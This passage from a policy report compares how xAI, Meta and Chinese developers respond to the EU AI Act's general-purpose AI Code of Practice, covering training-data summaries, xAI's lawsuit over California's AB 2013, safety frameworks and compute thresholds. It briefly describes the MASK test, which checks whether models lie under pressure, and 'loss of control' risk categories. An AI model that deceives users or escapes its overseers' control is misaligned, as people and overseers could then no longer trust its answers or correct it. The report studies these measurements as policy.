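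The last possible explanation is that xAI wanted to keep its training data secret. Both chapters it refused cover the sources of that data, while the safety chapter is mainly about what a finished model can do and how the company protects it. This fits better than a general dislike of disclosure, which wouldn't explain why xAI signed a safety chapter that requires it to send the AI Office detailed confidential reports. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gives xAI zero for explaining how users learn that their data goes into training. But xAI would have told the public little more by signing the Transparency chapter, because the Code's documentation form is also mostly confidential.

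### The same split in California

xAI has drawn a similar line at home. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

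xAI (2025) dated its safety framework for California's other AI law, SB 53, the following day. The company states there that the framework complies with SB 53, and the same document ends with its AB 2013 disclosure. Within two days, xAI had accepted the state's safety law, published what its training-data law requires, and asked a court to block enforcement of the second law. The disclosure is short. It lists broad sources, such as public internet data and data from users, and puts the total at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens".

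The lawsuit rests on three parts of the US Constitution: the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the arguments:

- California is compelling xAI to speak, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly fitted to it.
- The law is too vague for a developer to know how much it must disclose.
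- Forcing a company to reveal trade secrets takes its property unconstitutionally.

California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state can require more easily than other speech. It also says that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, although the institute, based at Columbia University, exists to defend free speech.

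xAI lost the first round. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would leave the constitutional questions open.

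xAI's European summary sits awkwardly with its argument in this case. In a brief of September 2026, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. By then it had published summaries for the EU with more detail than its California disclosure, including the size band for each type of data, the period in which its crawler collected pages, and the types of material it had licensed. Anyone in California can read them. xAI can limit a report to the AI Office to Europe, but not a page on the open internet, so the EU rule informs Americans whatever the Ninth Circuit decides.

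xAI has challenged other American laws too. It sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, according to *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. In July it sued over a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which generates images of real people with intimate parts that the original picture did not show. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a district court refused to suspend the ban in September, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and that the company appealed. gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported in October that xAI had stopped enforcement, presumably through the appeal.

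In both Europe and the United States, xAI has accepted rules that let it write its own safety framework and resisted rules about its training data, so hostility to Brussels is unlikely to explain why it signed only one chapter. Its objections did differ, since it complained about copyright in Europe and about trade secrets and free speech in California. It has also sued only in the United States, but the First Amendment probably gives it a better chance there than it would have in a European court.

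### The safety frameworks compared

xAI (2025) published the final version of its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, three weeks after it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. The framework doesn't mention the Code. Its latest successor, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, a month before enforcement began, cites the safety chapter in its footnotes.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
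|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it refers to | None | SB 53 | The Code's safety chapter |
| Risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | The Code's four compulsory risks |
| Harm it focuses on | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions a model may answer | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
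| Dishonest answers allowed on the MASK test | Fewer than 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No figure |

The two numerical limits were conditions for releasing a model. MASK is a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The MASK limit was loose because a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. But anyone with access to Grok could run the test and check whether it passed. The June framework names no tests and sets no limits, so outsiders have less to check than before xAI adopted the Code's terms.

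In other ways, the June framework is much closer to the Code. It follows the Code's sequence of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, and it provides for a full assessment at least once a year. xAI promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, which goes further than OpenAI's promise. xAI's two earlier frameworks allowed it to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed a risk found in testing.

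The Code also requires measurable risk tiers. METR (2025) offers developers a model framework, drawn mainly from the safety chapter, with a separate section on risk tiers. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers" for each risk but doesn't define any. The June version also drops the earlier section on third-party review, although the Code normally requires independent evaluators. The June version lists harmful manipulation among the four main risks but explains how xAI handles only the other three. The full framework that xAI must give the AI Office may fill these gaps.

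xAI has substantively changed how it addresses cyberattacks. In August 2025 it judged its models less capable than a human professional and relied on training them to refuse criminal requests. By June 2026 it acknowledged that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it had added filters and monitoring. As its models improved, xAI would have had reason to make these changes even without the Code.

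### What reviewers and EU authorities have said about Grok

Outside reviewers have not seen an improvement that matches the new wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published a few weeks after xAI's June framework took effect, gave the company a failing grade.

No action against xAI under the AI Act is publicly known, though xAI may be one of the unnamed companies to which the AI Office sent questions in August 2026.

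The known EU actions over Grok are based on other laws. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform in the EU. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a separate inquiry into the images. It had been investigating since April 2025 whether X could lawfully use Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

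These cases concern X's duties as a platform and as a holder of personal data, so they don't show that xAI broke its promises under the safety chapter. Sexualised images fall outside the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, so a company could follow most of the safety chapter and still release an image generator that causes this kind of harm.

X's response to the scandal shows that a company can easily vary some safeguards by location. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but would block them from generating new images of this kind only where such images are illegal.

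### xAI and the four tests

xAI has stayed in the EU market. It released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 there in the summer of 2026 and has appointed a representative in Tallinn, Estonia, to deal with the authorities under the AI Act.

It is uncertain whether xAI meets the EU rules. It has published training summaries about as good as those of the full signatories, though the first came late and both versions are vague about copyright. Its public safety framework lacks the tiers that the Code requires. Only the AI Office can tell whether the confidential documents are better.

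Only some of xAI's practices are the same inside and outside Europe. It has one public safety framework for all its models, and anyone can read its EU training summaries. But it has separate privacy terms for people in Europe, and X's block on some sexualised images depends on local law.

The Code's influence is easier to trace at xAI than at Google, whose framework never mentions the EU. xAI states in a footnote that it followed the safety chapter when it chose its four main risks. One of them, manipulation, was in neither of its 2025 frameworks. xAI added it eleven months after announcing its signature and one month before the AI Office could impose fines, which suggests that enforcement mattered more than the signature. xAI's training summaries are also a response to EU rules, but the relevant rules are in the Act, not in the two chapters that xAI refused to sign. Most of its other safety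 commitments predate the Code or also help it comply with SB 53.

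## Meta: refusing to sign while staying in the European market

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta announced that it would not sign it. No other large American developer refused all three chapters. But Meta stayed in Europe and has since released several AI models and an AI agent there. Its case therefore helps show how much signing matters.

### Kaplan's two objections

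Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave the company's reasons for refusing in a LinkedIn post, which Bloomberg Law covered the same day in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He wrote that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that this "over-reach" would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on it (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He gave no example in the post of an uncertain provision or an excessive measure.

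Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, called on the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to the financial news site TipRanks. The letter is weak support for Meta's decision, because its main request was to delay the AI Act. Mistral signed the letter and later signed the Code.

The Commission's reply was mostly about the consequences of not signing. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the Code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" (The Brussels Times, *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*) and warned that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny (Engadget, *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*). Neither remark answers Kaplan's objections, so those objections have to be checked against the text.

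The objection about legal uncertainty is partly right. A signatory promises "state of the art" safety measures without knowing what that will mean in two years, and following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act. The experts who drafted the safety chapter added another uncertainty, warning that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

But most of this uncertainty comes from the Act. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act's duties as high-level and the Code as non-binding guidance on how to meet them. Article 55, for example, requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it. A signatory can look up what the AI Office expects, while Meta has to decide for itself and find out later whether the AI Office agrees. Refusing to sign therefore adds to the uncertainty for most companies.

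Kaplan's objection is stronger for developers that publish their weights, as Meta did in July 2025. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) states that a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Code makes some allowance for open release. The commitment to protect weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them, and the developer only has to put a warning about infringing uses in the documentation. But the Code doesn't explain how to recall an open model.

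The second objection, that the Code goes beyond the Act, is wrong in a strict legal sense, because a voluntary document cannot add to anyone's legal duties. Article 56 also says that the Code must cover "at least" the Act's obligations, so the legislators left room for more. Some of the measures do ask for more than the articles they correspond to:

| Measure in the Code | Closest requirement in the Act | Difference |
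|---|---|---|
| Give business customers information within 14 days | Give them the information | Adds a deadline |
| Keep crawlers away from listed piracy sites | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Spells out the policy |
| Give rights holders a contact point for complaints | None | New |
| Always assess four named risks | Assess systemic risks | Removes some of the provider's choice |
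| Normally let independent evaluators test the model | Test the model, including by attacking it | Makes outside testing the norm |
| Take no legal action against good-faith testers | None | New |

The Code's measure on outside testing probably supports Kaplan's case best. The Act's annex on documentation mentions "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, which leaves the choice to the provider. Still, "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, since nearly every measure in the Code serves a duty already in the Act.

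Meta could answer that the difference between voluntary and compulsory is smaller in practice. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first formal requests showed that it expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is the standard, a company that refuses to sign still has to deal with the measures it objected to.

### What reached Europe, and when

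Meta's most severe exclusion of Europe came before the Code. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, some of them multimodal (able to process images as well as text). The terms for the multimodal models granted no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on these models. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and this time it covered the whole family because all the Llama 4 models are multimodal. The text-only Llama models had no such restriction.

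Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would hold back multimodal models from Europe, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment there. That dispute was mainly about privacy law and whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. The licence terms are therefore evidence that EU law can keep a product out of Europe, but not that the Code did.

| Product | First release | EU release |
|---|---|---|
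| Meta AI, the assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with text features only |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 models | September 2024 | No licence for EU residents or companies |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | No licence for EU residents or companies |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| Muse Image | July 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| Muse, the agent | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Unclear |

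With Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI unit, Meta broke with its earlier policy by keeping the weights closed. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Muse Spark (2026) gives 8 April, the day of the launch, as the date the company placed the model on the EU market. Meta's summary for Muse Image, an image generator, gives an EU date in the same week as that model's launch. These dates don't prove that every feature arrived in Europe at once, but they are a clear change from the eighteen months that Europeans waited for Meta AI.

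The Muse agent, which books trips and does other tasks for its users, took longer. Meta announced its arrival in the EU in *Meet Muse* (2026), three months after the American launch. But Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, had received the agent only two weeks before the EU, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026). EU rules can therefore explain at most about two weeks of the delay, unless Meta had planned to launch in Britain and the EU together and then split the launch. European users of Meta's AI glasses will wait some months longer for the agent.

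In October, Meta offered Muse Wonder, its most capable model, to developers through an interface and a coding tool, and planned to use it in the agent's paid tier (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). It is unclear whether developers in the EU had access from the first day.

Kaplan's warning that the Code would throttle AI in Europe has not come true for Meta's own models. But Meta never took on the Code's commitments, so it is a poor test of the warning.

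### Whether open weights change what Meta owes

Meta hasn't given up open release altogether. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. In early September it still planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and was undecided about version 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October it had not said what it would do with Muse Wonder.

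Constantin wrote in the October article that publication of Muse Wonder's weights "decides what it owes under the EU AI Act". This would be true of a small model, but the exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin had explained a month earlier, and Muse Wonder very probably is one. What the Act requires therefore also depends on whether the model has systemic risk and what its licence allows.

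| Release | Without systemic risk | With systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | All four Article 53 duties | All four, plus Article 55 |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | All four Article 53 duties | All four, plus Article 55 |
| Open weights, licence that qualifies | Copyright policy and training summary only | All four, plus Article 55 |

The weights make a difference in only one of the six cases. Llama 4 would not have qualified for the exemption even as a model without systemic risk. Besides shutting out European companies, its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, the kind of condition the Commission's guidelines rule out.

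Meta has not said publicly whether it considers any Muse model to have systemic risk, and it hasn't published their training compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in training. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold of 10^25. Llama 4 Maverick used only 17 billion of its parameters at a time and about 22 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24, below the threshold. Meta licensed the first of these to Europeans and not the second, which is further evidence that the duties for systemic risk were not behind the Llama exclusion.

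Meta's training summary for Muse Spark lists more than 10 trillion tokens in each of three categories (text, images and video, and audio). If Meta trained on 30 trillion tokens in total, the model would pass the threshold with about 56 billion active parameters. With 10 trillion tokens, it would need about 167 billion. Meta hasn't published a parameter count, so this calculation can't show whether Muse Spark passes the threshold. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that it can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but that doesn't show how much compute Meta used for Muse Spark, which is a more capable model.

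Meta's own claims about capability are more informative. The Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Meta later claimed that Muse Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. After making these claims, Meta would struggle to persuade the AI Office that its models fall outside the definition.

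Muse Glimmer is the most likely exception. With 30 billion parameters, it would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, unless the AI Office also counted the compute spent on the larger model Meta distilled it from. If its licence has no restrictions like those in Llama's, Meta needs only a copyright policy and a training summary for it.

Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk would make compliance harder. Meta would still have to assess and reduce the risks, but users could remove the model's safeguards by training it further, and Meta could not switch off their copies. Whenever Meta considers an open release, its safety framework provides for tests against attackers who can retrain the model.

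### How Meta shows compliance

Meta's training summary is the only public document that it has clearly written for the AI Act. Asked whether it has signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs, Meta answers "No". For the opt-out methods it respects instead, it links to a page about its crawlers, and it may update that page "from time to time". Elsewhere in the summary, Meta says its crawlers are designed to respect standard web protocols.

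Meta gives the same link instead of listing the main websites, although the law firm Pinsent Masons considers the list compulsory. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at least describe types of website there. Meta also measures its images, video and audio in tokens, although the template has separate units for them. It repeats one sentence to describe each type of data. It does disclose that it trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI.

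Even so, the AI Accountability Lab gives all three Meta summaries it has assessed a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as Claude Opus 5. The lab's preliminary list of missing summaries includes fourteen Google models and none from Meta, although Muse Wonder doesn't appear in any of its lists. Meta was also among the first seven providers to publish a summary in the standard form, according to Maynard's count in mid-2026. Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral, which had all signed the Code, had not published one by then. Signing the Code has made no visible difference to when providers publish these summaries or how good they are.

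Meta covers safety in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from 7 April 2026. The first version predates the Code, and Meta tied it to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed with other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta had also signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, so it does not object to such commitments in general.

The new version mentions neither the EU nor the Code, and several parts of it closely follow California's SB 53. It applies to models trained with at least 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", which is SB 53's threshold and wording. Meta can also include models trained with less compute because of their capabilities. The protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" also repeats the California law.

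The review clause almost certainly comes from the Code. Meta promises to update the framework at least every twelve months, with the same trigger for an earlier update that Google adopted in 2025. As in the Code, Meta will judge the framework by how it develops and deploys models both now and over the following twelve months. Meta may have copied the trigger from Google, but the wording would still have come indirectly from the Code.

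Meta's framework covers less than the Code requires. Meta assesses three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. It treats radiological and nuclear risks as a subject for further research, arguing that would-be attackers lack materials more than knowledge. The framework has no category for harmful manipulation, although it includes large-scale scams under cyber risks. It covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, which would exclude a slow shift in public opinion. Meta brings in outside experts only "where appropriate".

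Other parts compare well with the frameworks of companies that signed. Meta promises to continue developing a model at the critical risk level only if catastrophic risks are acceptable, while OpenAI makes no equally explicit promise about development. It also gives figures that outsiders can check:

- A model that solves at least 75 percent of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, has to take harder tests before Meta can rule out high risk.
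- A model above the moderate risk level should refuse, or answer safely, at least 80 percent of the questions in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40 percent when someone tries to get around its safeguards.
- A model that can do two-hour software tasks should score at least 40 percent on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used in its earlier frameworks.

These standards are undemanding, and Meta presents the second and third as examples that it may revise. But xAI, which signed the safety chapter, removed all such figures from its framework in June 2026.

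Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework more rigorous than the old one. This is true of the trigger for safeguards, since a model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to reach the upper risk levels and now only has to "substantially contribute" to one. But the prescribed response has become more permissive. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level.

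Meta has already used the second of these rules. Meta (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It released the model after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta promises to publish such a report for every frontier release, so in this respect the public learns more from Meta than it would from a signatory that did only the minimum.

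The rest of Meta's compliance is not public. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that Meta would have to work out its own way to comply. Meta has since published no statement of its alternative adequate means and no comparison of its measures with the Code's. It may or may not have sent the AI Office a longer safety framework that covers manipulation.

It is also unknown whether Meta received one of the AI Office's August 2026 requests, since Commissioner Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv who the recipients were. Meta had published training summaries by then, so the most common reason for the copyright questions didn't apply to it, though its answers on opt-outs could have prompted other questions. There is no public sign that Meta has faced the extra scrutiny the Commission warned about.

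### Why Meta refused

Of the explanations for Meta's refusal, open release fits Kaplan's post best, since Meta's leading models were open in July 2025 and parts of the safety chapter suit closed models better. But Mistral also publishes weights and signed the whole code, and OpenAI released open-weight models within days of joining the list of signatories. Open release can also no longer be the main obstacle, because Meta closed its flagship model in April 2026 and could have signed at any time since. It may not want to reverse a public refusal, or it may want to keep the option of opening its models again.

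When Meta refused to sign the Code, authors were suing it for copyright infringement over training on books from pirate libraries. Three weeks earlier, in June 2025, a federal judge in California had ruled for Meta but warned that such training would often be illegal. A claim about how Meta had obtained and shared the books was still open. Signing a document about piracy could have given Meta's opponents an argument. The Code's actual commitment is to keep crawlers away from listed sites, but Engadget describes it as a broader ban on training on pirated material, and others might have read Meta's signature that way. However, Anthropic faced a very similar lawsuit and signed the Copyright chapter. The lawsuit also can't explain why Meta refused the other two chapters, which it could have signed separately.

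Meta's source of income explains more of the difference between it and the other companies. Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, and in July 2025 it sold hardly any access to AI models, so it lacked the business customers who gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon a commercial reason to sign. This explanation could soon be tested, because Meta now sells Muse models to developers. If business customers lead companies to sign, Meta should become more willing to do so as those sales grow.

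Meta was also in several other disputes with Brussels. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. In October 2026 the Commission published an order requiring Meta to let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp on the earlier terms for up to three years while it investigates, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A company with this many open cases may see little value in goodwill from the AI Office, but Google has paid far larger fines and still signed the general-purpose AI code, and Meta itself signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026.

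The most plausible account combines these reasons. Signing offered Meta less than it offered the others, because Meta had few business customers to reassure. Signing also had more drawbacks because of Meta's open models and the lawsuit over books. Refusing to sign was selective compliance with respect to the Code, but it doesn't show that Meta complies selectively with the Act.

### Meta and the four tests

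Meta has stayed in the EU market. Its restrictions on Llama and the long delay before Meta AI launched there were partial exits, but they came before the Code. Since refusing to sign, Meta has launched at least two models in Europe at the same time as elsewhere and brought the Muse agent there within three months.

Whether Meta meets the EU rules is uncertain. It has published training summaries, but they lack a list of websites and a clear answer on opt-outs. Its public safety framework would fall short of the Code, but that does not necessarily breach the Act, whose Article 55 names no specific risks. Only the AI Office can judge the rest, and it has not commented publicly.

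Much of what Meta does is the same inside and outside Europe. It has one safety framework, publishes its safety reports for everyone, and has apparently trained one Muse Spark model for all its markets. The main exception is the Llama licence, which gave Europeans fewer rights than other people. This is the opposite of a Brussels effect, because EU law changed the terms only for Europeans.

The training summaries exist because of the Act. The safety framework, except for its review clause, is due more to Meta's 2024 commitments and SB 53 than to the Act.

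If Meta complied with the Act in substance and followed the same practices worldwide, it would still fit the theory of trading up, which concerns binding rules. Its case would even be better evidence than a signatory's. Meta gave up the lighter scrutiny and goodwill that signing was supposed to bring, so the only European reasons for its conduct would be the law and access to the market.

Signing seems to matter for at least one practice, which is including harmful manipulation in a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the safety chapter, and all four have since added harmful manipulation to a public framework. Meta did not sign, and it updated its framework nine months after the Code appeared without adding harmful manipulation. The comparison covers only five companies, and Meta's update came before the AI Office could impose fines. Meta's own review clause requires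 it to update the framework again by April 2027, when enforcement will be under way.

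## Chinese developers: absent from the list of signatories

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Baidu, five of China's leading AI developers, have not signed any chapter of the Code. The European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories contains no Chinese developer. None of the five has publicly explained why, whereas Meta and xAI gave reasons within weeks of the Code's publication. The five are also not in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office where signatories work on applying the Code consistently.

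It is unclear whether the five Chinese developers have taken the first formal step the Act requires of foreign providers, which is to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market (INNOQ's online copy of the provision, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected providers to have done this by the time it sent its first requests. xAI names a representative in Tallinn, but no appointment by any of the five is publicly known. They may have made appointments without announcing them, since the Act doesn't require an announcement.

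None of the five is publicly known to have received one of those requests either. Chinese developers could well have received the copyright questions, since some of the unnamed recipients were Asian and a missing training summary was one reason for sending them. But the Asian recipients could also be Japanese or Korean.

### Why Europe has less influence over them

These companies are a useful comparison group because the theory of trading up predicts that the EU will influence them less. A company that sells access to its models can lose European customers if it breaks the rules, but a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from a European download, so it has much less to lose. It also doesn't have to choose between complying and leaving the European market, because Europeans can keep using the weights either way.

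CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories and reach Europeans through GitHub and Hugging Face. Thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, so the AI Office's power to withdraw a model from the market would achieve little. The office is also small, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

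DeepSeek's record under European privacy law is a close parallel. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) found that the ban was still in force a year later and that the company was more reluctant to accommodate regulators in Europe than elsewhere. The article attributes the difference to enforcement leverage, accountability mechanisms and market incentives, which is broadly consistent with Bradford's conditions. But DeepSeek did eventually take meaningful steps to fix the problems. It may have favoured lenient countries, or it may have been too small a start-up to deal with every regulator at once.

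Alibaba fits the prediction less well. It sells cloud services in Europe, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Business customers like Siemens seem to have given Google, Microsoft and Amazon an incentive to sign, so Alibaba should have had some of the same incentive.

European officials told the American think tank CSIS that DeepSeek's success could have the opposite effect and start a race to the bottom, as other companies neglected safety to release similar models quickly (CSIS's *DeepSeek*). The American developers' frameworks don't clearly show this happening. Four have since added manipulation to the risks they cover, though Meta and xAI have also loosened or removed some of their limits.

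### How much the Act requires of them

The Act may so far require little of these developers. The developer of an open model under a qualifying licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and doesn't need an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

In the article on Europe's demand for Chinese models, Huxiu equates the threshold for systemic risk with about 70 billion parameters, but the Act sets no such figure. By the rule of thumb used above for Meta's models, a model that uses 70 billion parameters for each token would reach 10^25 operations only after about 24 trillion tokens of training. Many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute:

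| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |

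All four models are below half the threshold, although the estimates leave out some later training that the Commission also counts. The companies released these models before 2 August 2025, so they have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Newer models may well have passed the threshold.

The exemption doesn't cover closed models. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which it trained on about 36 trillion tokens, without publishing the weights. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how many parameters the model uses for each token, but more than about 46 billion would put it over the threshold. Alibaba would have to meet all four Article 53 duties for any closed model it sells in the EU, even one below the threshold.

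A training summary would be the easiest sign of compliance to check, because the Act requires one even for exempt models. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) gives the count as of five days after enforcement began. It is unclear how many of the 39 came from Chinese companies. A missing summary would not distinguish a Chinese developer from the signatories, since some of their summaries also seem to be missing.

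### Who answers for a downloaded model

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market. The developer that uploads it is then the provider, and the repository is not. What happens when a European company uses the model depends on what it does and on the licence:

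| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A European company hosts the model unchanged | The Chinese developer |
| It retrains the model with up to a third of the original compute | The Chinese developer |
| It retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | The European company, for its modified version |
| It builds the model into a product for the EU, although the developer has clearly excluded the EU | The European company |

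The one-third figure is indicative, but few companies approach it. To pass it with DeepSeek-V3, a company would have to train the model on almost 5 trillion more tokens. Firms that adapt a model to their own documents typically use a tiny fraction of that. The duties for the model therefore usually stay with the developer in China, which the AI Office will find hardest to reach. The European company still has to meet the rules for its own product, perhaps with little information about the model inside it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for such companies to report problems.

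A developer can shift these duties to European companies by excluding the EU in its licence. Tencent, another large Chinese developer, has released several Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Regulation is probably the reason, which suggests that EU law can influence a Chinese company, in this case by leading it to withhold models from the EU. The models in the table have no such exclusion, perhaps because their developers value European users or do not expect anyone to enforce the rules against them.

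### Safety documents compared with the Code

In its 2025 comparison of company policies with the Code, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, so it had no framework to compare with the Code's measures on release decisions, internal audit or board oversight. A companion table shows the same result for identifying and modelling risks. Neither table covers Moonshot or Baidu.

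Z.ai had disclosed a little more. It reported 20 to 30 full-time technical staff in its safety teams and a written policy of promptly telling a competent authority when tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI had no such written requirement at the time, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Z.ai's policy covers only models that fail its own test, so it requires much less than the Code's Model Reports.

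DeepSeek has published some safety tests. In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, it rated the R1 model's safety as moderate without the filters DeepSeek runs on its own service, and better with them. A European company that downloads the weights doesn't get those filters. The tests also don't replace a framework, which would have to state in advance what risk DeepSeek would accept.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. METR's list of 12 developers with such frameworks includes none from China, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised to publish one when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The absence of Chinese frameworks fits the prediction of weak European influence. But Chinese developers had no public frameworks before the Code either, so comparing them with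 developers elsewhere cannot show what the Code added there.

### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) give a broader view of open developers in *Studying AI Act Mentions*. They collected all the public models, datasets and applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each item), a million discussions and more than 70 million descriptions of changes for the AI Act's name, abbreviation or number.

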